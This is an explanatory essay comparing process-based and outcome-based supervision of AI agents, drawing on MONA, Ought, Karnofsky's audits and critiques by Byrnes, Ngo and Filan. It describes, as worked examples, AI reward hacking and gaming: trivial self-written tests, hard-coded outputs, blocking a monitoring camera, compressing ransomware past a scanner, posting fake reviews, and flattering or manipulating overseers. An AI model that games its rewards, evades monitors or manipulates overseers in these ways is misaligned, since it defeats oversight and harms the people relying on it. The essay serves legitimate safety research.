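# Supervising an AI agent's steps or its results: what process-based supervision gains in safety and costs in competence

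## Grading the result and grading the steps

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, opening files, running code or sending messages. After each action, it gets a response from its surroundings and acts again. Developers now build most such agents on large language models and shape their behaviour partly through reward, a number that rates what the agent did. In outcome-based supervision, developers base the reward on the final result, such as whether the agent's code runs or whether the customer's refund arrived. In process-based supervision, they base it on an overseer's judgement of the agent's individual steps and make no use of what those steps led to. The overseer may be a person, a model, or people and models working together.

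Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, disagree about which of the two to use. Training on results has produced very capable systems, but it rewards whatever produces a good measurement, including tricks. Judging steps in advance prevents some of the tricks, but it probably also makes the systems somewhat less competent.

### How reward reaches a step

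In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task and receives a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actions it took become more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. Nobody has to show the agent the right action. This description is nearly complete for a task with a single action, such as a chatbot writing a reply that a rater scores, because the score applies to that one reply.

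In longer tasks, it is harder to tell which steps led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose an agent takes thirty steps to repair a faulty program and gets a reward of 1 at the end because the program now passes its tests. The reward may be due to step 4, where the agent found the faulty line, and step 22, where it rewrote that line. Step 11, where it opened an irrelevant file, contributed nothing.

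Ordinary reinforcement learning works out which steps helped over thousands of attempts, not within a single one. In each attempt, it credits every action with all the rewards that follow until the end of the task, often shrinking later rewards a little for each step of delay. With shrinkage of 1% per step, a reward thirty steps away counts for about 0.74 of its value, so step 11 gets almost as much credit as step 22. Opening the irrelevant file happens about as often in failures as in successes, so its probability stays about the same on average, while finding the faulty line happens mostly in successes and becomes more likely.

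The strength of this procedure is that no one needs to know which steps matter, but for the same reason it can reward bad ones. If the agent had loosened the tests at step 22 and left the program broken, that step would have received the same credit.

Another way to make an agent take the future into account is to have someone else look ahead for it. *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah on a Google DeepMind training method of the same name, separates foresight that comes from optimization (the summing of later rewards just described) from foresight that comes from the reward itself. In the second case, an overseer sees the agent start its repair by reproducing the fault, judges that this usually helps, and rewards the step immediately. The agent still learns to do things that help later, but only those the overseer expected to help.

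### One question-answering system, trained three ways

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought describe the contrast between process and outcome supervision as a spectrum. A system that answers questions illustrates this well.

In the purest form of outcome-based supervision, a developer trains a single neural network to answer questions. Someone grades the answers, and training adjusts the whole network at once to raise the grades. If the network searches a collection of documents before answering, training also adjusts that search in whatever way raises the grades.

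At the process end of the spectrum, the developer splits the work among several networks. One turns the question into web search queries, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and another condenses a long answer into a short one. Each learns separately, from people's demonstrations of its job or their feedback on it. The network that picks extracts is graded on their relevance, whether or not the final answer is right.

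The mixed version keeps the chain of parts but trains one of them on the final result. Instead of copying human queries, the query-writer tries its own, and training strengthens those that lead to highly rated final answers. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. This approach is attractive because people are not especially good at writing search queries. But if the raters like confident answers, the query-writer could raise its score by finding pages that sound confident, and someone checking the extracts for relevance would find nothing wrong with them.

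A system with separate parts can still be outcome-based, depending on the signal that trains each part. MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data, consists of three networks, one of which looks like a model of the world. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that because training adjusts all three together to raise expected reward, the networks need not contain anything a person could interpret, only functions that predict well when chained. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based. They note that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent on the inside, because its layers take whatever form makes the network as a whole work.

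An overseer who grades an agent's steps is still grading results, only smaller ones. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, the alignment researcher Byrnes considers an agent that repeatedly thinks for a while and then prints a proposed step. The sequence of printouts looks like a process, but each printout is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw, so calling the method process-based struck him at first as "almost a shell game". The method differs from outcome-based supervision because the grade for a step does not depend on what happens after the step ends. It therefore matters where a step ends. In the research on MONA, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, and it can be a single click or hours of reasoning.

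### Gaming, in one step and in several

Reward hacking, or gaming, is behaviour that scores highly on the training measure but that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary for the high total reward.

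A student can game an exam in one step or in several. A student who doesn't know the answer to a question can get the marks in one step by filling the page with the terms the marker is looking for. Gaming an exam takes two steps if, for example, a teacher lets students submit the questions for their own oral exam. In April a student hands in five fair but easy questions, and in June she prepares only those and gets the top grade. The easy list would not have helped her without the preparation, and preparing only five questions would have left her badly unprepared for an ordinary list. A teacher who looked at either step separately would find little to object to.

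Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model much the same opportunity. The model reads a plain description of a programming problem, writes tests for it, and then writes a program that is graded by those tests. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the whole problem, so the model can first write correct but very easy tests and then a poor program that passes them. In some cases the model also used a single-step trick, writing a program that recognised each test by its input and returned the expected output from a long string of if-else branches, without solving the problem.

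Gaming over several steps is generally harder to catch than gaming in a single step, because no one step reveals it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, describes strategies whose steps are harmless individually but together produce unintended results. In the experiment Heath revisits, from the MONA paper, an agent moves boxes around a small grid and earns a reward for pushing one into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push two boxes in and collect the reward twice, though each step is an ordinary box move.

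Whether gaming takes one step or several depends partly on how the developers set up the task. If they had let the model submit its tests and program together, the trick of writing easy tests would have taken only one step.

### Three practices under one name

Writers use "process supervision" for at least three different practices.

For Ought, process-based supervision means decomposition, in which people split a long task into subtasks that each make sense separately and supervise the work on each one directly. The pure question-answering chain is an example. Ought hopes this will be safe because people understand what every part is for and each part contains little uninterpretable computation.

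Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a different version. He imagines giving an AI system tasks of the form "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans" and rewarding it for how the plan looks, not for how well it works when carried out. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is another example. Its training credits each action only with the reward it gets immediately, and the overseer's approval is a forecast, made before anyone sees the consequences, of how useful the action will be to the rest of the task. This version doesn't require people to understand how the agent arrived at its proposal. As Byrnes reads Karnofsky, an agent could brainstorm for five hours in a way no human could follow, then propose sending an email, and the arrangement would still qualify, provided that the agent had no contact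 with the outside world during those hours and that the judgement of the email was used to train only what the agent did since its previous step.

The remaining practice comes from research on mathematical and other reasoning. A process reward model is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution, typically for correctness. Developers can add these scores to training that still rewards every step according to the final answer. Farquhar and colleagues compare their own method with this research, which they trace to a 2022 paper by Uesato and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues. Their method also rewards individual steps, but they want developers to limit rewards based on outcomes and to keep information about outcomes out of the step scores. By the definition at the start of this section, combining step scores with credit for the final answer is not process-based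 supervision, because every step is still rewarded according to the result.

Even people who know the subject well mix these practices up. Byrnes reports that he first thought Karnofsky's proposal depended on limiting hidden reasoning, which is closer to Ought's idea, and that he needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to see that it didn't. The confusion matters because a claim that holds for one practice often fails for another. We can reasonably hope to know what a system is doing when it works through a well-decomposed chain, but not when an agent thinks unobserved for five hours. Similarly, evidence that step scores help a model reach right answers has little bearing on an agent whose training never includes the answer.

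In the experiment with the easy tests, Farquhar and colleagues trained models with identical rewards for each step and changed only whether the reward for the program also counted towards the writing of the tests. The models learned to write easy tests when it did and good tests when it did not. The setting had two steps and was designed to bring out gaming, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary training. It does show that grading the steps does not by itself prevent multi-step gaming if reward from the end of the task still counts towards earlier steps. The sections below therefore specify which practice each claim concerns: decomposition, training on advance approval, or step scores alongside the final answer.

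### Where the two sides part

Supporters and critics of training on approval agree on a good deal. Google DeepMind's own safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), claims that short-sighted training significantly reduces opportunities for gaming, but acknowledges that it also reduces performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval. The dispute is mostly about how large these effects are, and it centers on four questions.

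An agent may still game process-based supervision, because earning its reward from an overseer's approval gives it a strong incentive to make its steps look better than they are. Byrnes expects such an agent's explanations to drift into subtle manipulation, and into outright disinformation where the overseer can't check them. He still thinks this is much less dangerous than an agent learning to manipulate people into helping it escape.

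Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained their way will often look less competent than one trained on results, almost by definition, because its training does not aim at the total reward. They think this loss is worth accepting for strongly superhuman systems. Byrnes, who assumes that advanced AI will work much like learning in a human brain and not like today's language models, fears that the safe agent could be unable to do anything significant.

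An overseer can approve every step of a plan that is bad as a whole. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the route to a serious multi-step hack might also be the one that looks best to people at each step.

Step supervision may not keep results out of training. Stuhlmüller and Byun observe that a developer who tracks a single overall measure can almost always improve it by training the whole system end to end, so every developer of a step-supervised system has a standing reason to stop supervising steps. Results can also enter training without anyone deciding to use them, if the overseer's forecasts come from a model that learned to forecast from the outcomes of earlier attempts.

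## The case for supervising steps

The idea of judging an agent's actions without waiting for their results predates today's agents. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Most people who worried about advanced AI at the time imagined machines that pursue goals, and asked how to give them the right ones. Christiano suggested doing without the goal. At each point, his agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

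Arbital, a website that published explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, gives a more compact definition in *Abstract approval-direction*. A goal-directed agent tries to maximize a utility function U, which scores how good a state of the world is. An approval-directed agent instead picks the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection".

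In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the moves that win, while an approval-directed agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good. Christiano's approval-directed agent acts only when an action looks good to both itself and the overseer, so its decisions are no better than the weaker of the two could make. He thought this limit would matter little in most situations, and that mistakes would do less damage. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless too, and someone soon notices. By contrast, a goal-directed agent whose designers get its goal slightly wrong has a reason to hide the error from them, because they would correct it.

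A useful approval rating has to include a forecast of how much is at stake, even though the overseer gives it before anything happens. Christiano imagined an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, the expected rating for crossing falls to about −9, and the agent takes the detour.

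Later supporters built on this. Ought credits Christiano and Uesato with most of what might be new in its argument, and Byrnes reports that Karnofsky got his version mainly from Christiano.

### Tasks that supply no results

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought, give two arguments for process-based supervision, one of which would hold even if AI posed no danger. They want AI to help with forecasts over decades (such as a vaccine's long-term effects), policy, planning by people and institutions, and research on AI alignment. Results for these tasks are hard or impossible to collect. A developer who grades thirty-year forecasts by what happens must wait thirty years for the first grade, and reinforcement learning typically needs thousands of grades.

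Other tasks give results quickly. An AI system can find out within minutes whether a person kept watching a video or changed their mind in a short conversation, and testing a new toxic molecule doesn't take decades. If developers can train only on results, AI will improve fastest at these tasks. People would then have much better tools for persuasion and for making dangerous things, but no better tools for deciding what to do about them.

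Ought proposes splitting a long task into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge. Its example is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system first clarifies the question, including which kind of iron and which benefits matter. It searches for papers, then checks whether each study answers the question, whether its participants resemble the person asking, whether it is a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. It discards the studies that fail and summarizes the rest. If none are left, it loosens the question and starts again. A supervisor can see that a study of the wrong population got through without knowing whether the supplements helped this person.

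The argument shows that results are missing, but not that good steps can replace them. If nobody can check a thirty-year forecast, nobody can directly check that the approved way of making one works either. Ought's claim depends on people finding reliable ways to reduce long tasks to short ones. A developer could also train on the results of one-month forecasts and hope that the skill carries over to longer ones, and the argument doesn't show that this must fail.

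### Why a strong optimizer corrupts its measure

The other argument concerns tasks where developers do have something to measure. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can write down everything we want from a powerful system over the long run. Ought's example is an instruction not to cause side effects that we would dislike if we understood them.
2. Developers therefore train on a proxy, such as a rating or a sensor reading, which doesn't fully separate things that are good from things that seem good.
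3. For a capable enough system, corrupting the proxy will sometimes be easier than doing the job.
4. Training on results strengthens whatever raises the proxy, by any route.

The conclusion is that systems trained on results will eventually raise their scores by bad means, such as compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

Few people on either side dispute the first two premises. The fourth describes how reinforcement learning works, though a system must happen to find a trick during training before the reward can strengthen it. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Ought states as a condition: if corrupting the measure is easier, it will eventually happen.

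An agent that runs a factory might earn reward when a sensor in the chimney shows little smoke. An early version can only adjust the furnace, so it has to burn fuel more cleanly to get a better reading. A later version with the same reward can also get the sensor moved somewhere cleaner by sending one message to the maintenance crew. Good behaviour from the early version is therefore weak evidence about how the later one will behave. Anyone who continues to train on results has to keep the measure harder to corrupt than the job is to do, and has to manage this again each time the system improves.

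In 2022 Ought wrote that AI systems were not yet good at gaming people's metrics. This is out of date. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, language models learned to game their metric by writing themselves easy tests when training rewarded them for it.

As it stands, the argument also counts against supervising steps. An overseer's approval is a proxy too, and a strong enough optimizer could win it by misleading the overseer. Supporters also need the premise that approval is harder to corrupt than a measure of results, or that corrupting it does less harm. Karnofsky supplies such a premise in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*. An AI system trained on results can raise its reward by manipulating anything in the world that affects them. One trained on approval has to manipulate the person who reads and judges its plan. That leaves much less to manipulate,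 and people can watch it more closely, but manipulation is still possible.

### Trusting a whole because its parts make sense

Ought relies on a different premise, that people can understand what each part of a system is for. We already trust some things for this reason without having seen them work. When Stuhlmüller and Byun made the argument, engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it had a well-understood deployment plan and well-understood modules. They had no failure rate from earlier launches of such telescopes to rely on.

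The example leaves out that engineers test modules before launch. If a hinge jams in a test chamber, they redesign it. Reasoning about how the parts fit together gave them confidence in the whole telescope, but they trusted the parts partly because of test results. This is not much of a problem for Ought's version, since Ought wants developers to optimize each component for how well it does its own job. It is more of a problem for versions in which the overseer judges a proposed action and never learns the outcome, much as if engineers approved a hinge from its design without testing it.

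Ought's other examples vary in the same way. Programmers expect a program to work because they have reasoned about each function and line, but they also run it, and it often doesn't work. Archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from the layer of sediment around them, which they date by minerals that preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time. This is probably the best example for the argument, because no one can go back and see when someone made the tools. Even so, archaeologists can check the method against other ways of dating.

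Understanding the parts may also get harder as a system grows. A reader who replied to Ought's post doubted that a large system made of sensible parts is easier to predict than one trained for a known result in a known environment. A program of thousands of lines, each written by a person for a reason, can still fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The reader thought it is probably easier to automatically generate inputs that break the trained system, and so to guard against them. On this view, people should spend their limited time on specifying the result better. This fairly challenges the idea that understandable steps make an understandable whole, but forecasting and policy lack a precise result to specify.

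Ought also wants to keep the parts small because it worries about inner alignment failures, in which a system ends up with aims other than those its training rewards. These failures seem most likely to be dangerous when a model can hide a great deal from its overseers, such as whole branches of science that people can't follow. Small components have less room to hide things.

### Karnofsky's audits

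Karnofsky's version puts no limit on how obscure the AI system's thinking may be. He outlines the procedure on his Alignment Forum comments page, *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* fills in the details.

1. The AI thinks about what to do next, for up to a fixed maximum time, without acting on the outside world.
2. It proposes an action, such as sending a particular email or running a particular command.
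3. In most cases a simple script carries out the proposal at once, and the step has no effect on training.
4. In a small random share of cases, overseers halt the run before the action happens. They have the AI generate several alternative next steps, question it closely about its reasoning, and rate the alternatives by how good they seem.
5. Training moves the AI towards the alternatives that the overseers preferred. The adjustment applies only to what the AI did since it completed its previous step.

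If overseers audit one step in a hundred, a task of 300 steps gets three audits on average, so they can spend hours on each. The agent works on its own between audits, so this differs from locking an AI in a sealed room.

The procedure addresses one failure. Suppose an agent runs an online shop and posts a flattering review under an invented name. Sales rise a little, and nobody notices. Training on monthly profit reinforces the review along with everything else the agent did that month, so the agent becomes more likely to post such reviews, and later bolder ones. In the general pattern Byrnes describes, an AI system gains money or influence by means that people would reject, does better at its task as a result, is rewarded, and over time becomes more aggressive and better at hiding what it does.

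Karnofsky's procedure doesn't use the extra sales from the fake review in training. If nobody audits the review, it gets no reinforcement. If someone does, the overseer sees a proposal to post a review under an invented name and rates it below an honest alternative. The overseer doesn't have to know why the AI proposed it or what else the AI considered. Karnofsky therefore thinks the method delivers its full benefit without interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings. The AI may still do something harmful between audits, but training never reinforces a harmful action for having succeeded.

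Using each rating to train only the step it rates also blocks one way an agent could learn to manipulate its overseer. An agent could flatter its overseer in an email at step 10 and get a kinder audit at step 40. If training credited step 10 with the rating from step 40, the agent would learn to flatter. MONA's training rule is designed to block the same kind of credit.

Karnofsky and Byrnes at first disagreed about whether the AI has to be cut off from the world while it thinks. Karnofsky wrote that the idea was "not at all about boxing", the usual word for such confinement. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI with free internet access that is asked to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. While preparing its first proposal, the AI breaks into a website and reads a textbook that it should have paid for. This improves the proposal, so the overseer rates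 it highly and training rewards the break-in. Karnofsky proposed keeping the AI away from browsers and other tools only while it generates the alternatives for an audit. This works for Byrnes's example, but it means accepting his main point that the thinking that training rewards has to happen without access to the world.

More recent supporters have mostly turned the idea into a method and narrowed its scope. MONA, published in 2025, presented a formal version with experiments, and Google DeepMind's safety plan of the same year includes short-sighted training as one safeguard among several. Some supporters accept training on results when a task is short and its answer is easy to verify, but worry about long tasks whose success is hard to define.

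### What supporters do not claim

Karnofsky describes the benefit as little more than not rewarding dangerous behaviour over safe behaviour, and he accepts that at worst the training will reinforce "doing stuff that looks better to humans than it actually" is. He hopes that if training never favours unintended behaviour, there is some chance that such behaviour won't appear.

He also says that the method isn't meant to contain an AI that already has dangerous aims, though he has some hope that it could do so for early systems of roughly human ability. It would be a poor tool for that purpose. Auditing one step in a hundred can shape an agent's habits over many runs, but a single disastrous email would still have a 99% chance of going out unchecked. An agent that wanted to cause harm could also plan in private and propose something that looks innocent.

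Bad aims might develop even if training never rewarded a bad action. One way this could happen is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns an aim that matches its training signal during training but departs from it in new situations. Byrnes expects audits to do little to prevent this. An AI that thinks for hours before each proposal gets practice at planning, inventing strategies and predicting its auditors. It will form expectations about the future to help it predict what the auditors will say, and he thinks it will probably come to care about some of those expectations. Karnofsky agrees that this could happen but considers it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results.

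This disagreement rests on another about how people will build advanced AI. Byrnes expects it to depend heavily on reinforcement learning, much as he thinks human brains do. According to Byrnes, Karnofsky hopes developers can build it mostly by training models to imitate human text, which would make human-like motives more likely. Karnofsky maintains that his argument also works for a system trained only by reinforcement learning, as long as all of that training is process-based. But he then loses the reassurance that imitation provides, and the risk depends on how an AI generalizes from approved steps, which the audits don't control.

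Ought doesn't expect to eliminate training on results. It thinks we would probably be in good shape if, around the time AI begins to transform the world, most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of training on results. In 2022, Karnofsky classed process-based systems among "limited" AI systems, which are less useful and less dangerous than a company's most capable ones. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, he thought such systems alone were not very likely to achieve what a leading company needed from its AI. He gave them a supporting role, partly as checks on more capable systems.

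## How training on one step at a time removes the motive to game later steps

MONA takes the restriction in Karnofsky's audits, which he described in words, and builds it into the quantity that training maximizes, so we can calculate which behaviour the training will strengthen.

### Three quantities to maximize

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, meaning each situation it can be in. At step *i* the agent is in state sᵢ and takes action aᵢ. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy whose actions give the highest value of

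r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

The sum in the brackets runs to the last step of the task. The immediate reward, r(sᵢ, aᵢ), is the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state. γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies each later reward once per step of delay, so later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. E stands for expected value, an average over the ways the task could continue, since the environment's responses and the agent's own later choices are uncertain. Training pushes the agent towards actions that make the total large, so it ends up behaving as if it had planned ahead, even though it doesn't need to calculate any of this.

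Myopic optimization keeps only

r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

which is what remains of the ordinary total when γ is 0. This removes the useful foresight along with the harmful kind. An agent that books restaurant tables might receive a reward only when the booking goes through, so a myopic version would learn nothing from the clicks that lead there.

MONA restores some foresight by adding the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

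rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the instantaneous reward, which can be the old r, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. For the restaurant agent, rᴵ is 0 for every click before the last, while rᴬ is high for the "Book" link and low for the "Menu" link. Neither term contains a reward from a later step. The overseer may spend as long as they like on the forecast but may not wait to see the outcome.

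A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues uses the restaurant example to explain why they expect an overseer's occasional mistakes to do little harm. An inattentive overseer might approve the click on "Menu", but at the next step they can see that the agent is on the wrong page, approve going back, and then approve "Book". The commenter would also let the overseer see the page that loads right after each click, which slightly relaxes the rule about consequences to avoid careless errors.

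The two terms are easier to separate in theory than in practice. Farquhar and colleagues used a single score for each step in their language model experiments and didn't try to divide it into the two terms. Heath writes the whole objective as a sum of approval over the next *h* steps, so *h* = 1 is fully myopic and larger values restore some of the foresight of ordinary training.

### The easy tests, with numbers

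The MONA paper's programming task, in which a model writes the tests that grade its own program, shows how these quantities differ. David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, gave an example of an easy test in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025). If the problem is to count something in a list, the agent might check only that an empty list gives zero, then write a program that always returns zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grader gives any set of correct tests 0.9. The program that follows scores only 0.6 after thorough tests, because they catch its mistakes, and 0.98 after trivial tests. Later rewards are not discounted. Suppose also that an overseer can add an approval bonus of 0.2 for thorough tests, because they look more useful for checking a program.

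| Credit for the test-writing step | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.9 + 0.98 = 1.88 |
| Myopic training | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training with the bonus | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.7 | 0.9 + 0.98 = 1.88 |
| MONA | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.9 |

Broadly, training strengthens an action when its credit is above the average for that point in the task. If the agent starts by writing trivial tests half the time, the average under ordinary training is 1.69. Trivial tests are 0.19 above it, so they become more common. Under MONA the average is 1.0 and thorough tests are 0.1 above it, so thorough tests become more common instead. Giving the same bonus for thorough tests in ordinary training doesn't help, because the bonus would have to exceed 0.38, the later gain from the trick, for thorough tests to earn more credit. Under MONA any bonus is enough if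 training can distinguish it from noise.

In the actual experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the overseer's reward for the tests only a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. With the invented numbers above, the bonus would then have to exceed 3.8 to change the result of ordinary training, but a set of tests can score at most 1 for quality. The weighting doesn't affect which tests MONA favours, because MONA compares sets of tests only by their own scores.

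The row for myopic training is less reassuring, since a tie leaves open what the agent will do. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write, so an agent might well settle on them. Lindner answered that training would push in neither direction and that the model would initially be inclined to write ordinary tests. He thought the grader was probably the main reason the problem didn't arise in the experiment. The grader was a language model instructed to score each test for validity and correctness, and Lindner believes it also gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests.

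If he is right, this lean had the same role as the 0.2 bonus. But he and his colleagues didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the good behaviour came from the grader and how much from the model's habits. The lean was too weak to stop the trick under ordinary training, which used the same grader.

Lindner expects human overseers to have a similar bias, because steps that prepare for gaming usually look odd. An overseer only needs to rate the odd step slightly below the normal alternative, without working out what the agent is planning.

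Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to make money by using a computer and discovers ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. The developers scan all outgoing code. Under ordinary training, if the agent happens to compress the malicious code, the code gets past the scanner, the attack brings in money, and training rewards the compression step too. Under MONA, the reward for compression depends only on how the overseer judges it in advance. The overseer has no reason to prefer compressed code, so training should not encourage compression, even if the overseer never foresaw this way of evading the scanner. This argument is plausible, but an overseer who happened to like small files would approve the compression, and the agent would still learn it.

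### What each agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem using a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram shows the agent's decision at one step, the states that follow, and the rewards, and it marks the rewards used to train that decision. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. This incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to a marked reward.

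Under ordinary training, the agent's action changes the state, which shapes all later states, and the rewards from all of these states count. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step to the end of the task.

Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces, the instantaneous reward, and the approval for that action. The action still affects later states, but the agent gets no credit for rewards that follow from them. For example, writing trivial tests still makes the agent's next job easier, but that doesn't earn it any extra reward for the tests.

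Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, describes how strange this would be for a person. Every time you wrote an email, you would believe that the world was going to end just before you pressed Send, and that your boss would then read the email and judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. You would press Send, the world would carry on, and you would believe the same about the next email. You would care about the email's effects only so far as your boss could foresee them and have an opinion about them. Even a lazy or corrupt employee isn't like this, because employees know they will see their boss again next week.

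The proof is short because the conclusion follows directly from how the diagram is drawn. The result applies to a real training setup only if the diagram fits it. The diagram has no arrow from later states to approval. If the overseer bases approval on how the rest of the task went, that arrow exists, and the incentive to control later states returns.

A MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, so it gains by impressing the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues would let the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it, but they note that this can make single-step gaming more likely. For example, an agent that had written one trivial test could add a persuasive paragraph in favor of simple tests. But, as with Karnofsky's audits, the agent gains nothing by flattering the overseer now to get a better rating later.

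Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and Farquhar and colleagues say they cannot prove that MONA rules out any particular class of gaming. An agent can still set up a later trick by accident. Suppose an overseer likes short, readable tests and approves a set that misses most of the problem. At the next step, the agent looks for the program that scores best on those tests, and a bad program may do very well. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such combinations, because an agent is unlikely to stumble on a long sequence of steps that looks good and turns out badly. This seems right for long schemes, but a two-step trick like the easy tests is much easier to hit on by chance.

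### When approval forecasts the reward

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already criticized this kind of training in his 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. He argues that an overseer who wants a competent agent has to judge actions by where they will lead, which in practice means predicting the outcome and rating how good it is. If the overseer would wrongly rate some outcome highly, every step towards it earns approval, much as it would earn credit in ordinary training that wrongly rewarded that outcome. In one of his examples, a supervisor approves whatever seems likely to lead to more berries. Gaining power helps with collecting berries, so approval would teach the agent to seek power, just as a reward for berries would.

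The same thing can happen with the invented numbers. Suppose the overseer bases approval for a set of tests on an accurate prediction of the program's score, 0.6 after thorough tests and 0.98 after trivial ones. MONA then credits the thorough tests with 1.5 and the trivial ones with 1.88, exactly as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the later reward that the best possible policy could expect, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward. They offer this as proof that MONA can in principle find the best policy for any task, but if the original reward has a flaw, the optimal policy will exploit it.

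Ngo also shows that any system of approval can be converted into equivalent ordinary rewards. The reward for an action is its approval minus the highest approval available at the next step (multiplied by γ if later rewards are discounted). In the example, if the best available program scores 0.6 after thorough tests and 0.98 after trivial ones, thorough tests get a reward of 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 and trivial tests get 0.9 − 0.98 = −0.08. Ordinary training then adds the program's score, which brings the totals back to 1.1 and 0.9, the same as under MONA. Ngo concludes that a developer might as well use ordinary training.

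Supporters of myopic training agreed that the conversion works but saw no reason to do it. An overseer who gives approval has already worked out which action deserves the credit, and the conversion hides that information, so ordinary training has to discover it again. In response to the berry example, they argued that an overseer who sees an agent trying to seize power to collect berries will disapprove, so small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in a reward.

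Ngo's argument shows that short-sighted training is not safe by itself. The safety has to come from an overseer who judges something that the final measure leaves out, such as whether the tests would catch a bad program. But the example with the 0.2 bonus also gives a reason to prefer MONA. MONA trains the agent to take the honest action even when the overseer prefers it only slightly, whereas in ordinary training the later gain from the trick can outweigh that preference. The conversion avoids this only by subtracting the gain in advance, which requires the developer to know how well the best program could score after each possible set of tests.

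Filan raised a version of the objection with Lindner, using Ngo's example of an agent that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a finished book that sells well, and approves, without realizing that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that gaming over many steps could be an optimal policy even under myopic training. But he thought training was much less likely to arrive at such a policy, because the objection starts from an agent that already plans this way. Training changes an agent gradually, and each change has to look better to the overseer than what the agent did before.

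Filan answered with a story in which each small change does look better. An agent that designs chemicals happens to find one that is mildly toxic and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines trying it, feeling pleasantly woozy and giving it a thumbs up. The overseer takes this as a good sign and approves the chemical now. A slightly stronger version gets slightly more approval, and so on. Lindner said he could give no reason why this would not work in the story as told. Filan called the story unrealistic and granted that it might work only if the overseer reasons foolishly.

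They then worked out what an overseer has to know for MONA to fail. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a trick will earn a high reward has no reason to approve its preparation. One who foresees both the reward and the method, and sees what is wrong with the method, will disapprove. MONA fails when the overseer foresees the reward but either doesn't foresee the method or doesn't see what is wrong with it. Lindner thought this was less likely than either of the safe cases and could hardly think of good examples, but he accepted one. If the overseer relies on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, some traders may spot the trick and bet on a high reward, while the overseer sees only the forecast.

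Filan's other example was an agent that sets up a company, or writes a program, to pursue some goal. The overseer can check that the goal is right and correctly expect the company to achieve it without knowing how. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said he had no general answer. This example is probably more important than the one with the chemicals because it doesn't depend on anyone reasoning badly. People who hire a contractor often know what they will get but not how the contractor will do it. Lindner's optimism seems reasonable for tasks in which the overseer can picture each step, but less so for agents that delegate much of their work.

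### Aims that training never rewarded

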